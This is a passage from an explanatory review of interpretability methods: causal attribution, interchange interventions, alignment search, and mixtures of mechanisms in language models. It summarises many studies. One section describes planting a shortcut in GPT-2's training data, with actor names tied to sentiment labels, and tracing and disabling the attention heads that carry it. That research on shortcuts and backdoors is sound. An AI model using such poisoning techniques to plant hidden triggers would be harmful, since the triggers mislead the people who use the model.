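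Preemption is harder to recognise because it shows up only in the score, not in the answers. Suppose the shortcut, when active, switches off the general mechanism. The full score is then 2 − 1 = 1. Removing the general mechanism leaves the score at 1, while removing the shortcut lets the general mechanism act and raises the score to 2. The answer is still "yes" after either removal and "no" when both parts are missing, as in the table.

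Shapley values can mislead in this case. Computed on the score, they are 0.5 for the shortcut and 1.5 for the general mechanism, because half of the orders add the general mechanism before the shortcut. The general mechanism therefore gets three quarters of the credit, although it contributed nothing to the actual answer. Shapley values divide a total consistently among parts, but they don't identify which part produced the answer.

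All these results also depend on what replaces the part. In the original example, suppose the tester reverses the cue so that the shortcut contributes −2. The score is then −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, which doesn't exceed zero, so the answer becomes "no". The cue therefore made a difference to the answer compared with the opposite cue but not compared with a missing cue, and these findings are compatible because they use different contrasts.

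Dyrkolbotn describes a similar problem in the theory of causation. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him nothing, that change alone would have saved Bob, so the test of single removal identifies only Julie as a cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, no single change would have saved him. Halpern's definition, which allows joint changes, then counts both women as causes. Whether Jane is a cause therefore depends on Julie's alternatives, even though Jane did the same thing in both cases. Dyrkolbotn finds this unreasonable and prefers to count anything that contributed to the outcome as a cause. Whichever definition an investigator uses, readers need to know what each part was compared with.

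### Tracing the cue inside the model

Per-example tests also work on a model's components. Most language models process text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. If a heuristic depends on a few heads, an investigator can disable them and check whether the cue still affects the answer.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in the data they used to train GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on reviews that differed only in the actor's name. Inserting the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from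 70% to 33%.

To find the components responsible, they ran interchange interventions on one component at a time in 200 positive reviews that named the negative actor. Each replacement state came from the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender. One head in the last layer had by far the largest direct effect, and two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. The heads drew on information about the name from earlier components, especially in the first layer.

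As a check, Eshuijs and colleagues copied the states along this route into reviews with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy that the negative actor caused on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative reviews. Much of the effect passes through this route, but a substantial part must pass through others.

Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point. Based on the reported accuracies, the loss fell from about 20 points to 1 for the negative actor's name and from about 41 to 11 for the positive actor's. Eshuijs and colleagues had traced the heads using the negative actor, so the positive actor's name may partly work through other heads.

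The researchers had the advantage of knowing what the shortcut was, but they tested only names in film reviews and only one small model. A shortcut learned from ordinary text may be spread over more components. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, which is the problem of preemption again.

Tracing may show that a cue changes a head's state and that the head's state changes the answer, but these two findings don't establish that the cue changes the answer. Mueller explains why with another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. In a model, a cue might change one head while also changing another that cancels its effect. The investigator therefore has to test the cue's effect on the answer directly, as Eshuijs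 and colleagues did by changing the names.

### One head in one model

Mishra and colleagues looked for heads that made Qwen sensitive to irrelevant numbers. They chose 20 problems on which Qwen was strongly sensitive to a number with the same unit as the answer, and disabled four heads in layer 16 of its 28 layers. They measured the result as:

recovery = (drop before − drop after) / drop before

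A recovery of 1 means the drop disappeared. Disabling the four heads gave an average recovery of 1.87, and disabling head 11 alone gave 1.85. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02, and disabling the heads barely affected accuracy on 40 other problems, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

A recovery of 1.85 turns a drop of 2 nats into a rise of 1.7, so the correct answer becomes more probable with the misleading number than without it. The model still depends on a detail that should be irrelevant, but now in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues also report an average recovery of 0.97 after capping each problem's recovery at 1, but the cap hides this reversal.

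The effect was also partly nonspecific. Instead of disabling the heads, the researchers gave them the state from a problem with an irrelevant number to which Qwen was not sensitive. This alone produced a recovery of 0.59, and Mishra and colleagues attribute only about two thirds of head 11's effect to the sensitivity itself. The effect also depended on the kind of cue. Disabling the heads produced a recovery below 0.35 on four of five problems whose versions gave the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW.

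The same recipe gave no reliable effect in Llama or in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained to reason before answering. In DeepSeek, the recovery was 0.09, so the chosen heads did very little. In Llama, the recovery was 1.75, almost the same as in Qwen, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.5 to 6.7, which is compatible with no effect, a complete recovery, or a much larger drop than before.

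Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the formula, which divides by the original drop. If that drop is only 0.1 nats, a change of 0.3 nats in either direction gives a recovery of 3 or −3. Mishra and colleagues recommend repeating the test on problems where each model shows a large drop. Until then, we can't tell whether Llama has a similar head, and DeepSeek's result rules out a large average effect only for the heads tested.

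### What an attribution for one answer supports

In the torque problem, changing B's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer by 10.03 nats. This statement specifies the input, the contrast and the measure. The result does not show that the nearby number caused Qwen's error, because Qwen was wrong in all four versions. It also does not show that Qwen becomes less confident in proportion to how close an irrelevant number is to the answer. The largest drops came from near matches, but across 100 problems the correlation between closeness and the size of the drop was only 0.07.

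The same limits apply to the sentence about the key. If the investigator changes "cabinets" to "cabinet" and the model's answer changes from "are" to "is", then the plural noun, as opposed to the singular one, made the difference in that sentence. The model may still have identified the subject, since a general mechanism could have favoured "is" and been outweighed by the heuristic. If the answer remains "are", the investigator can't conclude that the plural noun had no effect, because something else in the sentence may have been enough to produce "are" without it.

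## Matching groups of inputs to different internal mechanisms

An assignment rule can predict which inputs get the heuristic's answer even if the model computes every answer in the same way. Interchange interventions, which replace part of the model's state on one input (the base) with its state on another (the source), can test whether two groups of inputs involve different internal steps. As a formula, the interchange intervention accuracy of a hypothesised algorithm is:

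IIA = swaps after which the model gives the predicted output / all swaps tested

Researchers also have to find the right part of the state to swap, because a model may spread a quantity such as the sum of two numbers over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which finds that part by learning a rotation of the internal state and swapping some of the rotated dimensions. Training adjusts the rotation so that the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

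An algorithm with an IIA of 70% could be exactly right about most inputs. If swaps succeed whenever both inputs belong to a certain group and fail otherwise, that group contains about 84% of the inputs, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. But the algorithm could also be misleading about every input, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, for instance when the base and the source have the same value for the swapped quantity. If 70% of the swaps are like this, a location with no influence on the answer would also score 70%.

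### A network that is always right but scores 81.25%

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network should answer "true" only if its two inputs, p and q, are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The model answers "true" if the score is above zero. The score is 0.05 when both inputs are true and negative otherwise, so all four answers are correct. The hypothesised algorithm stores p at h₁ and q at h₂, then checks whether both are true.

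When the base is "p false, q true" and the source is "p true, q false", replacing h₁ with its value from the source gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm combines the source's p with the base's q, which are both true, so it predicts "true" and the swap fails.

With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two locations, there are 32 possible swaps. Six of them fail, counting a score of exactly zero as "false", so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

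This makes the algorithm look mostly right, but a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps. The algorithm predicts "true" for the other eight, and the network answers "true" on only two of these, both of which replace a state with itself. Of the eight swaps that should change the network's answer, four do, all from "true" to "false".

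The failures come from the 0.05 terms. Without them, the score for two true inputs would be 0.45 + 0.5 − 1, which is below zero. The network therefore relies on the small amount of information each location carries about the other input, and the algorithm leaves this out. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one failed swap. A single update changed the weights slightly and raised the IIA to 100% without changing the four ordinary answers.

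### Giving each group of inputs its own algorithm

One way to handle an imperfect IIA is to look for inputs on which the algorithm fits perfectly. In the paper with the three-number example, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had labelled correctly and ran all one million swaps among them. They then searched for the largest set in which every swap succeeded, and limited their conclusions to that set. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set. The method also doesn't show what the model does with the other inputs.

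Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different groups of inputs to different algorithms. When adding three numbers, X, Y and Z, each candidate algorithm stores a different quantity partway through. The table shows each algorithm's prediction when the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 6, 9.

| Stored quantity | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| X | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Y | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
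| Z | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| X + Y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| X + Z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| Y + Z | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 |

The last algorithm is the trivial model. It predicts only that swapping the whole answer changes the output to the source's answer, so it does not specify any intermediate steps.

A combined causal model assigns an algorithm to each group of inputs. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and use the trivial model when X is larger. Pîslar and colleagues give a rule like this as a hypothetical example.

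To construct the groups, they first build an evaluation graph for each algorithm. Every input is a point, and every pair of inputs has a link with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps between them succeed. The IIA of a group is the average weight of its links. They then choose a faithfulness threshold, which is the lowest IIA they will accept in a group, and assign the inputs greedily:

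1. For each algorithm, rank the unassigned inputs by the total weight of their links.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the threshold.
3. Give the largest group to its algorithm and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and leave any that no algorithm can cover to the trivial model.

The result has a strength, which is the share of inputs about which the hypothesis makes a substantive claim:

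strength = inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm / all inputs

The network with inputs p and q shows how strength depends on the threshold. If we consider only the claim that h₁ stores p, which is part of the algorithm, the input with p and q both false has a link of weight 1 to each of the other three inputs. Those three are linked to each other with weight 0.5.

| Threshold | Group | IIA of the group | Strength |
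|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both false, plus one other input | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | Both false, plus two other inputs | 0.83 | 75% |
| 0.75 | All four inputs | 0.75 | 100% |

A lower threshold lets the claim cover more inputs but makes it less faithful to what the network does. At the other extreme, assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and a strength of zero. The example also shows that groups can appear even when a network doesn't switch between mechanisms, since this network computes the same sum for every input.

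### Results on addition and Boolean logic

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. The first four layers kept the numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the trivial model fit. In the layers between, the algorithm that stores X + Y fit better than those that store X + Z or Y + Z. They suggest this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

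They applied the greedy method to layer 7, using all 1,000 possible inputs. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms. For example, combining the algorithm that stores X + Y with the one that stores X covered more inputs than either did alone, and combining all the candidates covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, combinations no longer covered more inputs than single algorithms.

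The second task was to evaluate formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". Each formula has three places where "not" can appear, a connective that is either "and" or "or", and truth values for X and Y, which makes 64 possible inputs. Some candidate algorithms evaluate the brackets first and then apply the outer "not". Others use De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", to move the outer "not" inside the brackets. The table gives results for layer 10 at a threshold of 1, so every swap within a group had to succeed.

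| Stored quantity | Strength |
|---|---|
| Any one quantity alone | About 50% or less |
| X for some inputs, X after its own "not" for others | 75% |
| Whether X has a "not" for some inputs, X after its own "not" for others | 75% |
| Whether X has a "not" for some inputs, X after both its own and the outer "not" for others | 88% |

At a threshold of 0.8, each single algorithm covered all 64 inputs, so a second algorithm had nothing to add.

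These figures are less impressive than they look, because swaps with no effect could produce some of them. Under the algorithm that stores X, a swap should change the answer only if X differs between the two inputs and the rest of the formula allows X to matter. Each condition holds half the time, so an ineffective swap gives the predicted answer about 75% of the time. Ineffective swaps would also fit this algorithm perfectly on the 32 inputs where X is true, since exchanging one true value for another should change nothing, and this alone gives a strength of 50%. The algorithm that stores X after its own "not" could then cover 16 of the remaining inputs in the same way, raising the strength to 75%.

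The real swaps had some effect, because the single algorithms reached an IIA of at least 80% over all 64 inputs. But the strengths of 50% and 75% aren't evidence of that effect. The 88% is eight inputs above what ineffective swaps could achieve with one group per algorithm. The addition task is a much better test. Two inputs have the same X only about 10% of the time, so ineffective swaps could give each algorithm a perfect group of only 100 inputs out of 1,000.

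### Testing the groups on other swaps

Pîslar and colleagues chose the groups and calculated their IIA from the same swaps, and describe no separate set of swaps for testing. This favours groups whose swaps succeeded by chance. If every swap succeeded at random 80% of the time, a thorough search of 64 inputs would still usually find a group of about 11 in which no swap failed. For the logic task, they also trained each alignment on 4,096 swaps, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form. The training and scoring swaps therefore probably overlapped heavily, which adds to the problem.

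Both tasks are so small that the graph contains every possible input, so there are no new inputs to test on. An investigator could still train the alignment on one set of swaps, choose the groups with another, and score them on a third. In the random example, the IIA of the lucky group would then fall from 100% to about 80%.

The scores also exclude swaps between groups. If an analysis divides 1,000 inputs into two groups of 500, about half of all swaps have a base in one group and a source in the other, and none of these count. A combination of algorithms may therefore score better partly because it has fewer swaps to explain. A useful control is to allow a single algorithm two groups as well. If it covers as many inputs as the two algorithms did, the second algorithm explains nothing extra.

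Pîslar and colleagues report how large the groups are, but they don't report a property that the inputs in each group share. Without such a property, the partition is just a list of inputs and can't be used to predict how the model would handle an input that isn't on the list.

### Groups that follow a rule

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a test of this kind in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They group inputs under one algorithm and require at least 98% of the pairs in a group to succeed in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict an input's group and test it on inputs outside its training set.

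In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to answer who filled a particular container. The hypothesised algorithm stores the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24% of all pairs succeeded in both directions. The classifier found a simple rule that the algorithm works for the first three sentences and the last one. The group this rule selects had an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%.

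Ineffective swaps can't explain these scores. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the swaps in the group should change the answer, so swaps that had no effect would score only about 25%. But the rule shows only where the position algorithm works, not what the model does with the six sentences in the middle. A weighted mixture of mechanisms may describe its behavior there better than a switch to another algorithm.

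In a less convincing experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that stores the main language of a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within each of two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a part of the state with no influence on the answer would score just as well. Li and colleagues conclude that the part they found separates a few major languages and doesn't represent language in general.

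To avoid counting such empty successes, an investigator can calculate IIA using only swaps that should change the answer. For the sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues required only that each perfect set contain at least one such swap. That is a weak requirement for a large set, since 300 inputs form 44,850 pairs.

Li and colleagues also show how groups can arise in a trained model that doesn't switch mechanisms. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and tested whether one location in the model stores the final answer. The IIA was about 78%, and the inputs formed two groups, each with a high IIA. In one group, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the answer was always "true" and no swap should have changed it. Further searches found C at this location and "A and B" elsewhere. The model was combining these two values in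 the same way for every input.

### When the swaps themselves mislead

A high IIA on new swaps still doesn't guarantee that the model uses the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment will match any network to any algorithm if the alignment can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained flexible alignments on language models with random parameters, which can't do any task. The IIA still reached 100% on swaps held out of training, for sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", because the alignment did the computation that the model couldn't.

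Pîslar and colleagues allowed only rotations, which are much less flexible. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found false matches with alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations. They tested an absurd algorithm that makes a verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model Pythia-1B doesn't do this, yet swaps could make its choice of verb depend on the subject's gender. The alignment had joined two directions in the model's state that the model itself doesn't join, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that influences the verb.

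The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. Sutter and colleagues looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swapping the dimensions they found gave the predicted answers, but deleting those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly seems to need them, although Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may compensate for a deletion. An investigator who finds a high IIA should also delete the located part, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the score the alignment can produce alone.

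### From toy tasks to heuristics

Pîslar and colleagues describe their experiments as proofs of concept. They used a small model trained for one task at a time, and could list every input and several plausible algorithms. The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs, so an evaluation graph for 10,000 sentences would need about 100 million swaps per algorithm. Sampling the inputs makes this feasible, but researchers then need a rule to assign the remaining inputs to groups. Every algorithm they considered gives the right answer on every input, so the experiments didn't test whether the method can separate a heuristic from a general mechanism.

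Applying it to the sentences about the key would require two changes. The first is to keep the inputs the model gets wrong. Geiger et al. and Li et al. excluded wrong answers so that they wouldn't mistake a failure of the model for a failure of the algorithm. When testing for a heuristic, excluding wrong answers would remove the conflict sentences in which the heuristic determined the verb.

The other change is to fix the groups before running any swaps. Suppose the assignment rule is that the nearest noun determines the verb when four or more words separate the subject from the verb. The investigator sorts new conflict sentences by this rule, then swaps the number of the nearest noun in some and the number of the subject in others. Each swap is between sentences for which it should change the answer. If the model switches algorithms as the rule predicts, the nearest-noun algorithm should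 have a high IIA on the long sentences and a low one on the short sentences, and the subject algorithm the reverse. If both algorithms have intermediate scores in both groups, the rule does not describe the mechanism, even if it predicts the model's answers well.

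## Measuring several mechanisms inside one prediction

If both algorithms get intermediate scores in both groups of sentences, the model may be blending the two mechanisms in every sentence. Sentences about keys are a poor test of this because the only possible answers are "is" and "are", so different mechanisms often predict the same verb. In a task with more possible answers, one interchange intervention can test several mechanisms at once if each predicts a different answer.

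### A pair of inputs with a different answer for each mechanism

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) built such pairs to study how language models look things up in a list. Each input lists people and the food or drink each one loves, followed by a question about one of them.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
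| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The model normally answers "tea" for the base and "pie" for the source. The experimenter takes the source run's state at the last word, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copies it into the base run. The new answer depends on what the copied state contained.

| Mechanism | What the state carries over | Answer after the swap |
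|---|---|---|
| Positional | The question is about the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing that matters | Tea |

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions like "Who loves tea?" These models process text from left to right, so when a model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't yet store "tea" with the name. When it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer to "Tim" with that word, and later retrieve the pointer to answer the question.

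To build a pair for other mechanisms, an investigator writes down what each mechanism would carry over from the source, then rearranges the two inputs until the predicted answers all differ from one another and from the base's normal answer.

In this example, "pie" is also the normal answer to the source, so the model would also output it if the copied state already contained the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base. The model didn't output "cod" at the layer they used for their swaps. It did one layer later, so it was able to output a food that was missing from the list.

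### Looking things up in a long list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks with the same structure, on topics such as objects in boxes or musicians and their instruments. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks and two of the models on all ten. They swapped the whole state at the last word, so they didn't have to search for an alignment that might have produced a false match.

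The best earlier evidence for a purely positional mechanism came from lists of two or three groups. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but explained only about 20% of them when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive mechanism. The rest matched none of the three but clustered around the position that the positional mechanism pointed to, which suggests that the model's record of position is imprecise in the middle of a list.

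How much the other mechanisms mattered depended on the question. In groups of three, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it was the last. Both contributed when it was the middle item. The same general pattern appeared in the other models and tasks.

### A formula for the mixture

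To measure the contributions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives every item in the list a score:

score = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the position carried over from the source, and the curve can be wider in the middle of the list than at the ends. The lexical and reflexive terms each add points only to the item their mechanism predicts, and the number of points depends on that item's position in the list. The formula converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

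Suppose in the example with four pairs, the positional term gives 2 points to "jam", 1 each to "ale" and "pie", and 0.1 to "tea". The lexical term adds 1.5 to "ale" and the reflexive term adds 2 to "pie". The scores are 2.5 for "ale", 2 for "jam", 3 for "pie" and 0.1 for "tea", which give probabilities of 30%, 18%, 49% and 3%. "Pie" is the most likely answer, but a third of its score comes from the positional term.

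Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers about musicians, with 20 groups in each list. They also fitted versions with terms left out. The table shows how similar each version's probabilities were to the model's, where 1 means identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer is first item | Answer is middle item | Answer is last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
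| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional term only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. The comparison with 0.44 exaggerates the value of mixing. The exact position alone puts all its probability on one item, so it scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability over several, and this is why it does worse than a uniform guess. When its probability is spread in a bell curve, position alone averages 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

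These ablations remove terms from the formula and leave the language model intact. Another experiment tested the model more directly. When the lexical or reflexive pointer referred to a word missing from the base, the model used position instead, and its answers were spread around the indicated place. Position can therefore act as a backup, as in preemption.

The formula also simplifies how the mechanisms interact. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby items, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. A nearby reflexive answer suppressed the lexical one. A sum of three separate terms can't represent either interaction, although its fit of 0.95 suggests that they are small on average.

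### Longer text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups to make the lists more like ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, the balance between the mechanisms stayed about the same as the text grew about tenfold. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional mechanism and the answers clustered around its position became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

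Language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weaker lexical mechanism and less precise tracking of position might together explain this, but they tested the idea only with added filler. The number of groups has a separate effect from length, since padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list changed the results little.

### What the averages can't distinguish

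Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to averages, so its fit doesn't establish that the model blends mechanisms on each input. In a list of 20, the three mechanisms can point to 8,000 combinations of positions. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 swaps with different words and averaged the resulting probabilities.

Suppose "ale" and "pie" each have an average probability of 50% in one combination. The model might be blending, giving each word a probability of 50% in all 150 swaps, or switching, giving "ale" a probability of 100% in 75 swaps and "pie" a probability of 100% in the other 75. The averages are the same in both cases, so the formula would fit both equally well.

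The averages do provide evidence about switching by position. Each average keeps the three positions fixed, so a change of mechanism between the ends and the middle of the list would make the averages differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found large but gradual differences, which fit a change in the weights better than an abrupt switch. But inputs with the same positions and different words could still rely on different mechanisms.

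Looking at the 150 swaps separately would help distinguish switching from blending. If every swap divides the probability between "ale" and "pie", the model isn't switching. If every swap strongly favours one of the two words, the model may be switching, but blending with little randomness can produce the same pattern.

A better test measures the effect on each input. The investigator replaces "Ann" in the source with a name missing from the base, so that the lexical pointer has nothing to match, and records how far the score of "ale" falls on each input. If the model blends the mechanisms, the score should fall on nearly every input, including those where "pie" was the answer. If it switches between them, the score should fall only on inputs where the lexical mechanism determined the answer. The score has to be the raw one, before conversion to probabilities, because changing one item's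 score alters the probabilities of all the others.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic may involve hundreds of mechanisms, compared with three for looking up a word. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". Interchange interventions on one component at a time showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, and that later layers of neurons produce the answer.

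They then repeated the test on single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. To find out what these neurons do, they recorded each one's activity for many pairs of numbers. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range.

To classify each neuron, an automatic procedure compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that satisfied a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was above 0.6, the neuron counted as implementing that rule. For each of the four operators, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons matched at least one rule.

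Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that satisfied the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that apply to each problem. So for each problem, they also found all the rules that applied and switched off the neurons that best fitted them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer for the rules that applied left almost no correct answers at any stage of training they tested.

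Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each slightly raise the score of the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Their experiments are good evidence that these neurons help produce the answers, but weaker evidence against an algorithm, because the neurons act late in the computation. Similarly, breaking parts of a calculator's display would ruin its answers, however the calculator does its sums. A neuron that is active only when the result is between 150 and 180 must receive information about the result, and classifying the neuron doesn't explain where that information comes from.

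The bag of heuristics also doesn't explain the models' errors well. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average, and those neurons gave the right answer only slightly less support in total.

### Evidence for a more structured way of adding

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They studied the addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama3.1-8B and in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also tested. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

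They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, as on a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding these angles gives 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the line provide the rest of the answer.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated nine values from each number and used them to reconstruct the model's state. They inserted this reconstruction into a problem with a different first number and measured how far the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.2 points, the complete original state by 8.3, and a standard statistical summary of the same size as the helix by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

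Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the end of the problem. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. However, they couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices, which is the central step of the proposed clock algorithm. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses.

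The two accounts are partly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons in GPT-J whose activity repeats each time the sum increases by 10. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could classify such a neuron as implementing a rule about the last digit of the result. The accounts disagree about whether these neurons all read from one shared representation of the sum or apply separate rules to the input. The helix experiments support a shared representation in GPT-J, at least for problems it gets right. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the additions correctly, and the patching experiments excluded the rest, so they don't show whether it uses the same method when it fails.

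### Pathways that run side by side

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced parallel pathways in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model from features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then graphed how the features influence one another on one prompt and tested the graph's main predictions by changing features in the original model.

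Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could recall an answer memorised from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route in the model they studied. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They report that the model uses a shortcut alongside this route.

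Both routes lead to "Austin", so either one alone may be enough to produce the answer. The swap to California shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Measuring that would require removing each route separately and both together. Even then, some of the shortcut might be missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes.

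Their account of addition also has two pathways, which Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, summarise as coarse and fine-grained processing of the numbers. Suppose a coarse pathway finds that 48 + 27 is between 70 and 79, and a fine pathway finds that the last digit is 5. Only 75 fits both, so the model needs both pathways to get the right answer, whereas in the Dallas example either route to "Austin" might be enough alone.

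### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If a model's arithmetic rules worked only for problems written in symbols, they would be narrow heuristics. Naganna and colleagues therefore tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models' accuracy depended on the format. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 97% of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

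When each format was analyzed separately, some neurons were among the most important for all three. For addition and subtraction, the models still worked almost normally when these shared neurons, about 100 to 500 per layer, were the only ones active in the later layers. Switching them off did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons at random.

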